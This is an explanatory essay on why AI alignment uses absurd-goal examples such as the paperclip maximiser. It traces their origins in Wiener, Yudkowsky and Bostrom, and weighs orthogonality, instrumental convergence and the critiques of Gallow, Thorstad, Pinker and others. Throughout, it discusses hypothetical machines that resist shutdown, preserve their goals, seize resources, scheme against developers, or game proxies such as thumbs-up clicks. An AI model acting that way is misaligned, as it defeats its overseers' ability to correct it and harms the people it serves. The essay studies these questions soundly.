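# Why AI alignment examples use absurd goals, and what those examples hide

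## What are the standard examples, and where did they come from?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users want. The best-known illustrations of misalignment are absurd-goal examples, in which an imaginary machine pursues a goal that is plainly worthless to people. In the most famous one, a machine far more capable than any human tries to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning the Earth into paperclips. Philosophers, bloggers and AI theorists introduced most of these examples between 2003 and 2015, when nobody had much experience of aligning general-purpose systems. Developers now have that experience, and in most of the failures they have met, the goal seemed reasonable and the system passed its tests.

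### The basic terms

"Alignment" has a modest sense and an ambitious one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained both in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris, published by MIRI as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). The modest task is to get an AI to do one thing, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, without wrecking everything else. The ambitious task is to get it to do the right thing in general, on the scale of whole civilisations.

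Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives its customers useful answers. Usefulness is the true objective, meaning what the designers or users of the system want from it. Nobody can measure usefulness directly across millions of conversations, so the company counts how often customers click a thumbs-up button. The clicks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Clicks will not always match usefulness, for instance when a customer approves of a confident but false answer. Misspecification is this kind of difference between the true objective and the one developers give a system or train it on.

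If the company trains its assistant to collect clicks, and the assistant learns to do so, the objective is at fault. Researchers call this outer misalignment. Training could still go wrong even if clicks tracked usefulness perfectly, because it adjusts the machine's internal settings until the behaviour scores well, and quite different internal goals can score equally well on the same conversations. If the useful answers in training happened to be the long ones, for example, the assistant might learn to pursue length. This is inner misalignment, in which training on an objective produces a system that pursues something else. People have told the paperclip story for more than twenty years without agreeing on which of these two failures it illustrates.

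### Wishes that came true

The oldest relative of the paperclip machine example is the Greek myth of King Midas, who asked a god to make everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that his food turned to gold too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied stories like this one to automation.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells several tales about magic, though not the story of Midas. In one, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot remember how to stop it. In another, W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple get a talisman that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the machinery has killed their son, and that the company admits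 no responsibility but is sending £200 as consolation.

Four years later, in his book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained that the couple's mistake was not specifying that they wanted the money without losing their son. Magic in these tales is "singularly literal-minded", he wrote, and it grants a wish exactly as worded, whatever the wisher meant. He expected learning machines to do the same. He applied this to nuclear strategy, arguing that a machine that learns from war games would pursue victory as the rules of the game define it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless somebody had written survival into the definition.

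Wiener used the genie to illustrate losing control of a machine and the Monkey's Paw to illustrate asking it for the wrong thing, though people often lump the two together. In the genie tale he retells, a fisherman frees a genie who has sworn to kill whoever releases him, and survives by talking him back into the jar. Nobody in the tale gets a wish. In an earlier essay, from 1949, which Vice quotes, Wiener worried that the genie would not willingly go back in the bottle. Later AI writing combines the two images in a genie who grants a wish to the letter and ruins the wisher.

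Wiener also gave an example without magic, in which a bottle factory's owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Maximum productivity is a sensible goal for a factory owner, but at some point it stopped serving his purpose, and no one noticed in time. Wiener thought the timing was essential. When people pursue a wish by ordinary means, they can compare the intermediate results with what they had hoped for and turn back. In the later book, he wrote that the danger is greatest when the process is indirect and nobody can tell how far the wish has come true until the very end. Safety devices help against dangers that engineers already understand, but he had little faith in them against the others, which "do not bear a label on their face".

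These people all ask for things that someone might reasonably want: gold, £200, a full water butt and a productive factory. The same is true of the directive in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands", an early science fiction example that Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, included in a timeline of ideas about AI risk. Machines are directed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they do it by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

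### Goals that nobody has

Examples with worthless goals came later. According to Muehlhauser, the idea that a superintelligence (usually defined as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) might optimise for something "pointless" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1970. Several such goals have since become standard examples.

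Two of the standard examples are mathematical. Writers usually credit the first to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, a machine has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was unproved when the example arose. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the encyclopaedia of a community blog that hosted much early discussion of alignment, describes a version in which the machine might convert all available matter into computer processors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the other goal, computing digits of pi, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This goal suits the story because the digits never end.

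The stamp collector comes from Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015), a video for the computing YouTube channel Computerphile, he described a machine with an internet connection and the single goal of collecting as many stamps as it can. It starts by buying stamps online, but could then turn to human bodies, because they contain atoms that could be made into stamps. In Computerphile's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (early 2017), Miles left the stamp collector behind to look for what the channel's description calls "a more concrete example of the problem".

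In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a story on his site Wait But Why about Turry, a robotic arm that practises writing a friendly marketing note by hand. The small start-up that built Turry wants as many notes as possible, in ever better handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and goes on writing notes. The story doesn't fit neatly with the other standard examples, because a company might well give a machine this task, and the absurdity lies in the scale on which Turry pursues it.

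The LessWrong Wiki's entry is about paperclips, but it also includes goals that people do care about. A machine with the goal of eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporising all humans. One that counts smiles as a proxy for happiness might cover the galaxy in tiny smiling faces. The entry uses all of these examples to make the same point, which suggests that the goal never strictly had to be worthless.

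### Two sets of paperclips

The earliest known paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological change. The discussion was about whether hostile AIs would have any redeeming qualities, and Yudkowsky expected only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems "stupid" to us only because we bring our whole moral make-up to the question. He told no story around the paperclips and did not present them as a new idea.

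Bostrom's paperclip example appeared in the summer of 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was then at Oxford, and the paper is in the proceedings of a conference held in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August. Archived copies of his homepage lack the paper on 29 July and include it on 5 August. Bostrom (2003) first mentions paperclips while arguing that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might willingly serve humanity, he wrote, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

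These dates put Yudkowsky's example nearly five months before Bostrom's, but that is weak evidence of who had the idea first. Academics write conference papers well before the conference, so Bostrom may have written about paperclips by March. Each man knew the other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and for a long treatise on friendly AI, but credits nobody for the paperclips. Either man could have got the idea from the other in conversation, or both could have got it from a third person.

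When Harris asked who had invented the paperclip example, Yudkowsky answered, in MIRI's transcript, "As far as I know, it's me", and then, "It could still be Bostrom." Somebody had searched the list archives for him, and if the idea began on that list, he was the first to write "paperclips". He believes an earlier, fuller message exists, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have claimed the money. People have also searched the archive of SL4, another list, which Yudkowsky founded, and found no mention of paperclips before June 2004, when writers already treated the idea as familiar.

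An older exchange between Yudkowsky and Bostrom bears on the idea behind the paperclip example. In a December 1998 mailing-list message that quotes Bostrom's reply, Yudkowsky (1998) had argued that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings could be relied on to see it. Bostrom doubted that being superintelligent implied being moral. The paperclip machine is a compact way of stating that doubt, which Yudkowsky clearly shared by 2003.

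Reference works have not settled the matter either. The old LessWrong Wiki credited Bostrom. The entry later moved to the present LessWrong site and the Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment researchers. The Alignment Forum's edit history shows that editors first wrote that the idea arose in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, then changed this to say that the first mention was Yudkowsky's, on the Extropians list. The surviving documents support this last version as a claim about the earliest mention, but they can't show who had the idea first.

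### The sentence after the paperclips

Bostrom mentions paperclips again near the end of his paper, in the passage that later writers quote. He lists ways people might fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a machine that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

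He went on to say that the same kind of mistake could, "more subtly", produce a world "that we might now judge as desirable" but that would really be a "false utopia", because some of what people need in order to flourish would be gone for good. He then warned, much as Wiener had, that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it.

The paper that made the paperclip machine famous also described a plausible failure, the false utopia, right beside it. Anybody can see that a planet of paperclips is a disaster, but people would approve of the false utopia, perhaps until it was too late to reverse. This difference matters for prevention, because a panel of sensible reviewers would quickly reject a programming team's plans for the paperclips but might well approve its plans for the false utopia.

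Of Bostrom's two examples, only the paperclips became famous. They got encyclopaedia entries and, in 2017, a popular online game in which the player is the machine. The LessWrong Wiki entry quotes Bostrom's line about the Earth and space turning into paperclip factories, but stops just before "More subtly", which introduces the false utopia. Bostrom gave the false utopia one sentence, with no central object and no account of what was lost, so a reader can't picture it. He described the whole paper as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas".

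### Paperclips or squiggles

In the best-known version of the paperclip example, someone who runs a paperclip factory puts an AI in charge and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. Educative, a training company, teaches a similar version in one of its courses and describes "the paperclip problem" as a failure of outer alignment, meaning a problem with the instructions that designers provide.

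Neither of the 2003 texts contains that story. Bostrom's programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system rather than asking for paperclips, and he doesn't say what they were trying to build. He still describes an error in what people specified, and the rest of his paper fits that reading. It recommends giving a superintelligence an "explicit motivational architecture" with a clearly identified top goal. Such a machine pursues the goal its programmers write down, so the difference between outer and inner misalignment hardly arises. Researchers coined those two terms in 2019, for systems that get their goals from training.

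Yudkowsky has said that he meant something else. He told Harris, according to MIRI's transcript, that the example began as a reply to someone who felt that humans had no business constraining minds greater than their own, since whatever such minds created would surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that an AI scaled up without proper control would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the machine seeks the outcome with the highest score, which might happen to be some tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. In this version, no one wanted paperclips. The builders were aiming at something sensible but lacked the technique to make the machine adopt it, so it ended up with an accidental goal. "Paperclips" stands for anything that would still look pointless to an observer with the broadest possible sympathies.

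He had two objections to the factory version. He said that the first advanced AI will come from a laboratory trying to build one rather than wake up by itself in a factory, and that the people in that laboratory won't be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He attributed that plot to Hollywood, where a story needs conflict and the conflict requires someone to be stupid.

Someone who knows only the factory story may conclude that we can solve the problem by writing better instructions, or just by not giving silly ones. In Yudkowsky's version, better instructions don't help, because the machine never adopted its instructions. He has continued to object to the popular version, and in 2022 he wrote on Twitter that the lesson people draw from it is false.

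However, there is little evidence that he meant all this in 2003. In his March message, he wrote of "manufacturing" paperclips. He didn't mention molecules or indicate how the machine got its goal, so the message fits either reading. The fuller account rests on what he remembered fifteen years later. He may have remembered correctly, and the missing message may say what he thinks it says. But the only known 2003 text that explains where the paperclip goal comes from is by Bostrom, who attributed it to a design mistake.

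The editors on LessWrong nonetheless rebuilt their entry around Yudkowsky's reading. The entry, now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the Alignment Forum, defines the machine as one that maximises "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". According to a historical note in the entry, many people took the example for an outer failure when the intended lesson was an inner one. The note first presented that intention as fact, but somebody later edited it to say only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it, as the edit history on the Alignment Forum shows.

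Several readers of the site objected to the renaming. They argued that the paperclip maximiser, as people ordinarily understand it, and the squiggle maximiser are different ideas with different implications, and that a shared origin does not make one a better name for the other. They also argued that retagging old posts about paperclips as posts about squiggles erases a widely used concept from the record. One of them granted that the paperclip story is a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles are a more likely end point than paperclips or anything else.

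The objectors have the stronger argument about names. Bostrom published a paperclip example with its own meaning, and it keeps that meaning even though Yudkowsky intended a different one. The rewritten Alignment Forum entry also supports the objectors. Most of the text under its new title still describes a machine that maximises "the number of paperclips", so readers find both ideas under one name. Yudkowsky does have a point about the technology. Developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing the goals in by hand, so it is natural to worry that a trained system could have a goal nobody chose.

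Through all of this, the entry has kept one explanation, that its writers picked paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir no strong feelings.

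## Why choose a goal that nobody would want?

A goal that nobody is likely to give a machine would be an odd choice for a warning about a likely accident. It makes sense if the aim is to refute an assumption, namely that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to want something worthwhile. Written out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
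2. So a machine far more capable than people could have a final goal that is worthless to them, such as making paperclips.
3. Whatever its final goal, such a machine would usually achieve more of it with more resources, and with nobody able to switch it off or change its goal.
4. If it cared about nothing else, it would take the resources and get rid of anyone in the way.
5. So a highly capable machine could destroy humanity without any wish to harm it.

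A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom named the argument's two main claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. The argument covers only what could happen, and none of its steps concerns what people are likely to build.

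### One case is enough

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, a definition that leaves out wisdom and kindness. His thesis is about which combinations of that skill and a goal are possible, so one clear case can support it. A single possible exception refutes the view that every highly intelligent being must have decent aims. The exception needs a worthless or bad goal, because a superintelligent machine devoted to medicine would fit that view.

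Nobody has built the paperclip machine, and describing it doesn't show that it's possible, since people can describe perpetual motion machines too. So the example needs arguments to support it.

One of Bostrom's examples uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, a goal might be irrational in some deep sense, and an agent could still pursue it with great skill.

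Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopaedia entry that Yudkowsky edited with others, has a more direct argument. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat and do useful research along the way. The planning is the same whether the planner wants the money or just the paperclips, so a machine that wanted only paperclips could do it too.

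Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and some goals are too complicated for any agent to use. Setting those exceptions aside, he argued in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who still denies the thesis must believe that nobody could ever build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to a machine of merely human intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine would ask the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips and then take that option, so the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

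These arguments seem to me to succeed, though partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires so little, which also makes the thesis modest. Some philosophers prefer a definition on which an intelligent agent must also have reasonable ends. Arbital fairly replies that redefining the word does not reduce what a paperclip maximiser could do.

### Taking malice out of the story

Bostrom's list of convergent means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a use for all of these, since it can calculate more digits with more computers and none if somebody turns it off.

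A harmless goal is the best way to show that the pursuit of a goal can itself be dangerous, because it rules out other explanations. If a machine built to win wars killed millions of people, we would blame the goal. If the machine wanted revenge, we would blame its malice. Neither explanation works for a machine that makes paperclips, so the reader has to look for the danger in the pursuit itself. The LessWrong Wiki opens its entry with Yudkowsky's line "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", which he continues by noting that people are made of atoms the machine can use for something else.

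Curing cancer would be a worse example than making paperclips because readers want cancer cured. They may start weighing the cure against the harm done to achieve it, or suspect the writer of opposing medical research. A goal of making paperclips doesn't provoke these reactions.

However, the standard paperclip goal is neutral only in its content. The machine's goal is to make *as many paperclips as possible*, so no amount of steel is ever enough, and it has *no other goal*, so it has no reason to hold back. Much of the recent criticism of instrumental convergence is about how far the danger depends on those two features.

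### Would most goals really lead there?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the general claim. He granted Bostrom's side a good deal, including that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that, without careful design, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. In his model the agent's desires assign a number, D(W), to each way the world might turn out. The agent then judges an action A by its expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome would be if it did A:

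EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

Gallow drew each outcome's number at random and independently of the others, with the same average for all of them. So in a one-off choice between any two actions, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

Biases do appear when there are more options or a series of choices, and Gallow found three. First, the agent leans towards actions with predictable results. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of an action's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²), which is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and ½ for an action with four equally likely outcomes. The wider spread makes the predictable action more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Second, the agent leans towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected. Third, it leans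 towards choices that leave it more choices later. For example, if it will see five prizes, one a day, and can keep only one, the first day's prize has a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait.

Gallow showed that a bias towards having further choices doesn't always favour survival or power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, the bias favours Russian roulette. Gallow concluded that the convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false", and that learning what future systems will want takes empirical work. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve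 its goals.

Gallow's random desires are much stranger than a desire for paperclips. Goals in the ordinary sense give similar scores to similar outcomes, so a machine that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will also like one with a thousand and one. Gallow's agent might love the first world and loathe the second. His result therefore counts against the claim that nearly every conceivable set of desires leads to grabbing resources, but not against the paperclip example, because a machine that wants paperclips has an obvious use for more steel.

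The paperclip maximizer can illustrate resource hoarding because its goal has no limit. Gallow contrasts it with an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Bostrom had earlier noted in a footnote that a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources forever to check and recheck its count, provided that the extra checking didn't set back anything else it cared about. The milk agent doesn't meet that condition, because every check delays the milk.

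The other feature, having only one goal, matters just as much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointed out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the claim that certain things would *help* agents reach their goals to the claim that agents are likely to *pursue* those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A catastrophe would require an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. The paperclip machine disempowers humanity because the example gives it nothing to weigh against paperclips. An example can legitimately stipulate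 this, but the stipulation isn't evidence that real machines would be equally single-minded.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought it might not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, such as the machine in the usual paperclip story.

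### The premise about probability

The argument becomes a forecast only if we add the premise that the machines people actually build will probably have goals of this kind. The economist Bryan Caplan noticed that this premise was missing when Yudkowsky sent him the case for worry in four numbered statements. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted the account of what a paperclip maximiser would do, but he doubted that AI would improve very suddenly. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky needed to claim that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found this plausible, though only because governments would build such machines on purpose.

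In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that "only probabilities matter", though he was talking about how fast AI would improve. He then asked whether Caplan thought machines as un-nice as a paperclip maximiser were improbable unless governments made them deliberately. That was the right question, but thinking about paperclips can't tell us how likely such machines are.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and its defenders have mostly been careful about this in print. Bostrom added a footnote explaining that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. Arbital presents the thesis as the claim that at least one possible agent has a given goal, which leaves open what any researcher would want to make. Armstrong expected the first AIs to come from a particular team aiming at a narrow set of goals, and he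 thought the thesis was useful to that team mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to give an AI good goals.

But Bostrom also made claims about likelihood, which the possibility argument doesn't support. He wrote that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. In his conclusion, he called a superintelligence devoted to pi "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This was a reasonable guess for systems whose goals programmers write down, because counting is easier to specify than kindness. In trained systems, how easy a goal is to produce depends on the data and the training method.

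Critics say that many people treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Hardly any of those goals are compatible with human survival, so a random draw would almost certainly be fatal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts some of the blame on the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the poll was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, so the results reflect the wording as much as the readers' understanding. The post has better evidence that people assume a random draw in its quotation from Rob Miles, who created the stamp collector example. He asked "why should we believe we will hit the target?" if we have no specific reason to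 expect a draw from a tiny part of the space.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticised a similar argument, that trained AIs will probably scheme against their developers because so many different goals would lead them to scheme. They objected that it assigns every possibility equal probability without good reason. By the same method, we would expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since far more possible networks do that than generalise well. In practice, trained networks often generalise well, because training favours some solutions over others.

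Defenders reply that the argument always came with a condition. *Counting arguments in AI safety* says to draw the conclusion "absent a good reason" to believe that training selects for the goals we want. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming was Belrose and Pope's main target, answered that counting possibilities could reasonably worry someone who knew nothing about the biases of training. He also granted that positive evidence about those biases could make scheming look quite unlikely.

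I think the defenders are right that ignorance is a reason for caution, and the critics are right that it is a poor basis for estimating probabilities. Neither side can derive a probability from the size of the space of possible goals. Both have to look at what training does, which they can't learn from a story about a machine whose goal is fixed from the start.

### How the example became a forecast

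The political scientist Keith Dowding has described how philosophers' examples go wrong in this way. His *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) distinguishes five uses of an imaginary case: to illustrate a claim, to serve as an analogy for a messier situation, to show a difference by comparison, to test a general theory, and to represent a structure that other situations share. One case can have several uses, and the paperclip machine has been used in all five ways.

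Bostrom listed paperclips alongside sand and pi to illustrate his thesis that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The same example can challenge the belief that intelligence guarantees goodness, and for that purpose the machine only has to be possible. The LessWrong Wiki compares making paperclips with curing cancer and concludes that the disaster is the same with either goal. Someone who likens a chatbot to the paperclip machine has to explain how the two are alike, including how each got its goal. A writer interested in the structure of the problem can drop the paperclips and describe a powerful system pursuing a goal that leaves out something people need.

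Dowding's list does not include forecasting. To forecast, we would need to know how often real development produces such a goal, and an imaginary case doesn't contain that information. Any claim that the case's lesson applies to real systems needs a separate argument for its external validity.

Dowding warned that people often misuse a standard example by taking it out of context, sometimes after its form has changed. His history of the trolley problem shows how. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five people and towards one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and asked *why* the bystander may divert the trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five. Thomson assumed at the time that the bystander may divert the trolley, but many people now think the problem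 is whether the bystander may do so.

The paperclip machine began as an example in arguments about what kinds of mind are possible. Later retellings added a factory and a careless owner and left out the arguments. Without the arguments, a story in which a machine destroys the world sounds like a prediction, so people reasonably ask whether anyone would really build such a machine. Replying that no company would is a good objection to the prediction, but it doesn't address whether intelligence guarantees decent aims.

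## Would an intelligent machine really misunderstand us so badly?

A common objection to the paperclip story is that a machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity would also understand that nobody wants a planet of paperclips. If the machine's goal is simply to make paperclips, the orthogonality thesis answers the objection, because the machine hasn't misunderstood anything. But the objection is harder to dismiss for the many other stories in which somebody asks for something sensible and gets a horrible version of it.

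### Smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised the objection in 2006 to defend his own plan. In a 2001 article, he had proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use what those machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent ones, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

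Yudkowsky used this plan as an example of failure in a draft book chapter on AI risk. He asked whether a superintelligence with values like these would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard replied that it would "certainly not be fooled" by them, since anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face.

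In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that people measure "stupidity" by how far something is from their own criterion. Covering the galaxy with smiley faces would be a stupid way to do what Hibbard wanted, but a machine that scores smiley faces as smiles isn't trying to do that. He also wrote that "The AI *is* the code," so it can't look over the code, spot the programmers' mistake and hand the code back.

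Six days later he made the point more precise. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, since comparing the two images pixel by pixel shows that they differ, but he questioned how it would *classify* them. Suppose programmers label three human smiles as positive training examples and a collection of dogs, cats and boats as negative ones. The rules "human smiles are positive" and "anything shaped like a smile is positive" both fit all of these examples. They would label smiley faces differently, but the training examples don't include any.

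Yudkowsky quantified this in a later essay, *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, which allows 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them all into positive and negative. Each new labelled example halves the number of sortings that still fit, but an enormous number remain however many examples the programmers could realistically collect. As with the other counting arguments, we can't infer from this which sorting the training would favour, but it shows that the examples alone can't guarantee the right one.

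Hibbard (2006) replied by email that people agree on categories all the time, and that a machine would learn to agree with them too if it were rewarded for doing so. By then he had given up on fixing the machine's notion of happiness in advance. In his 2004 version, one part of the system keeps learning what people count as happiness, with their agreement as its reward, and another part learns to act in ways that produce happiness as people define it. Yudkowsky thought the change made no difference, because the machine could now fill the galaxy with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

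Hibbard was right that machines can learn human categories very well. His 2004 plan resembles current practice, in which developers train a reward model on human judgements and use it to score another model's outputs during training. But Yudkowsky was right that a machine can know a category well while its developers reward it for the wrong thing.

Hibbard's plan was also much more sensible than a plan to make paperclips. Happiness is a decent thing to want for people, and faces and voices are reasonable evidence of it, so sensible reviewers might well have approved the plan. Its most likely faults are ordinary. People smile out of politeness or when somebody flatters them, and they stay cheerful if nobody tells them the bad news. A machine that collected smiles in these ways would be collecting real smiles from real people, so being better at recognising faces wouldn't help.

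The two men hardly discussed faults of that kind, though Hibbard tried to by listing what a fairer test of his ideas would include. The machine would predict each person's long-term happiness, combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason simply to increase the population, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing miserable people. Whether a plausible objective works depends on details like these. Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken and compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

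### Pinker's two premises

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker later made a similar objection to a much larger audience. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he discussed the paperclip and smiley-face examples, along with a machine that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He called these scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises he found absurd. The first is that humans could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and "yet so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. The second is that the AI could be clever enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but still cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

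Pinker supported his point about testing with the history of safety. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he saw no reason why engineers would stop being careful. This is a good objection to the factory version of the paperclip story. A machine with the goal of turning everything into paperclips would probably do something alarming in a trial, and the owner would switch it off.

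But Pinker himself attributed the fall in deaths to feedback from accident statistics, and that feedback only works if people can recognise and count the accidents. An assistant's false answer that gets a thumbs-up is harder to recognise than a collapsed bridge, because it is recorded as a success.

Careful tests can also miss a failure when test conditions differ from those of use. *Magical Categories* retells a story, which Yudkowsky warned might not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They had 200 photographs, half of them with tanks. They trained the network on 100 and kept the other 100 for testing, and it classified all of those correctly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the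 empty forest on sunny days.

Nobody in that story acts stupidly. Yudkowsky thought that a machine's own growing abilities could change the conditions in the same way. While a machine is weak, it can get people to smile only by pleasing them, so it behaves well in every trial. Once it has other ways of producing smiles, its makers can no longer predict much from those trials. This is a conjecture about machines far more powerful than any he could examine, but it doesn't depend on anyone skipping the tests.

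Pinker argued that interpreting what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. This is a strong objection to the idea of an intelligent machine that acts like a literal-minded genie. Any system that can plan a murder to get the couple in "The Monkey's Paw" their £200 can also work out that they would rather keep their son.

Yet earlier in the same essay, Pinker dismissed the fear of power-hungry robots on the grounds that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." The remark applies equally to obedience. Intelligence lets a machine work out what a speaker wants, but its training determines whether it acts on that. Similarly, a salesman who earns commission on extended warranties may know that a customer wants honest advice and sell her the warranty anyway.

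Language models have given this distinction some practical importance. When OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) proved fairly good at following directions and respecting moral limits, some people thought MIRI's researchers should admit that alignment was easier than they had expected. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that human values had turned out to be easier to specify than MIRI's writings suggested, since developers now had a model whose judgements about good and bad outcomes were close to those of ordinary people. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having believed that AIs would fail to understand human values.

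Understanding is useful in Barnett's argument because a model that can tell a good outcome from a bad one can help developers write a better objective. Developers couldn't get this help from the tools of 2003. But it only works if they train on the model's judgements, which then become a proxy with errors of their own.

### Would it at least know that killing people is wrong?

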